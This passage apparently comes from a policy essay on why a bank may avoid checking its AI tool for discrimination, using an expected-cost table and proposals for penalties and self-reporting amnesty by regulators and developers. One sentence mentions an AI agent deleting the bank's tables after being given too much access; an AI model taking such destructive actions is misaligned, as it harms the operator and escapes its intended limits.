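|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 10% of €10 million | €1 million |
| Looks and stays silent | 10% of €20 million | €2 million |
| Looks and reports | Certain | €3 million |

The figures are invented, but their order is realistic. Not looking is the cheapest choice, and harsher penalties for concealment make the bank even less inclined to look. The bank doesn't know in advance whether the tool discriminates, but this reduces all three figures by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. Looking also costs something in itself.

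Wright and colleagues describe the same incentive in New York as "deliberate ignorance". They cite research by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) on when it pays a company to report its own violations. In the example, honesty would become the cheapest choice if the chance of discovery rose above 30%. It would also be the cheapest if staying silent cost more than €3 million and a penalty for failing to monitor added more than €2 million to the expected cost of not looking. The authorities could achieve the same result by reducing the cost of reporting to below €1 million, for example by waiving fines for companies that come forward early.

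The bank has a stronger incentive to monitor when it suffers the harm itself. It will look for a programmer who steals its data or an agent that deletes its tables. But it may not want to tell the developer, since a report could reveal that it gave the agent far too much access, or lead a nervous developer to suspend its account.

A developer could remove part of this fear by promising not to suspend customers for violations they report themselves and promptly correct, unless people are in immediate danger. It could also accept reports without customers' names and agree not to use them as evidence in indemnity disputes. The promise should cover only reports that arrive before the developer asks, because dishonest customers might otherwise report only what the developer was about to discover. The developer can't make the same promise on behalf of a regulator or a court, and the bank's lawyers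 will probably worry more about those.
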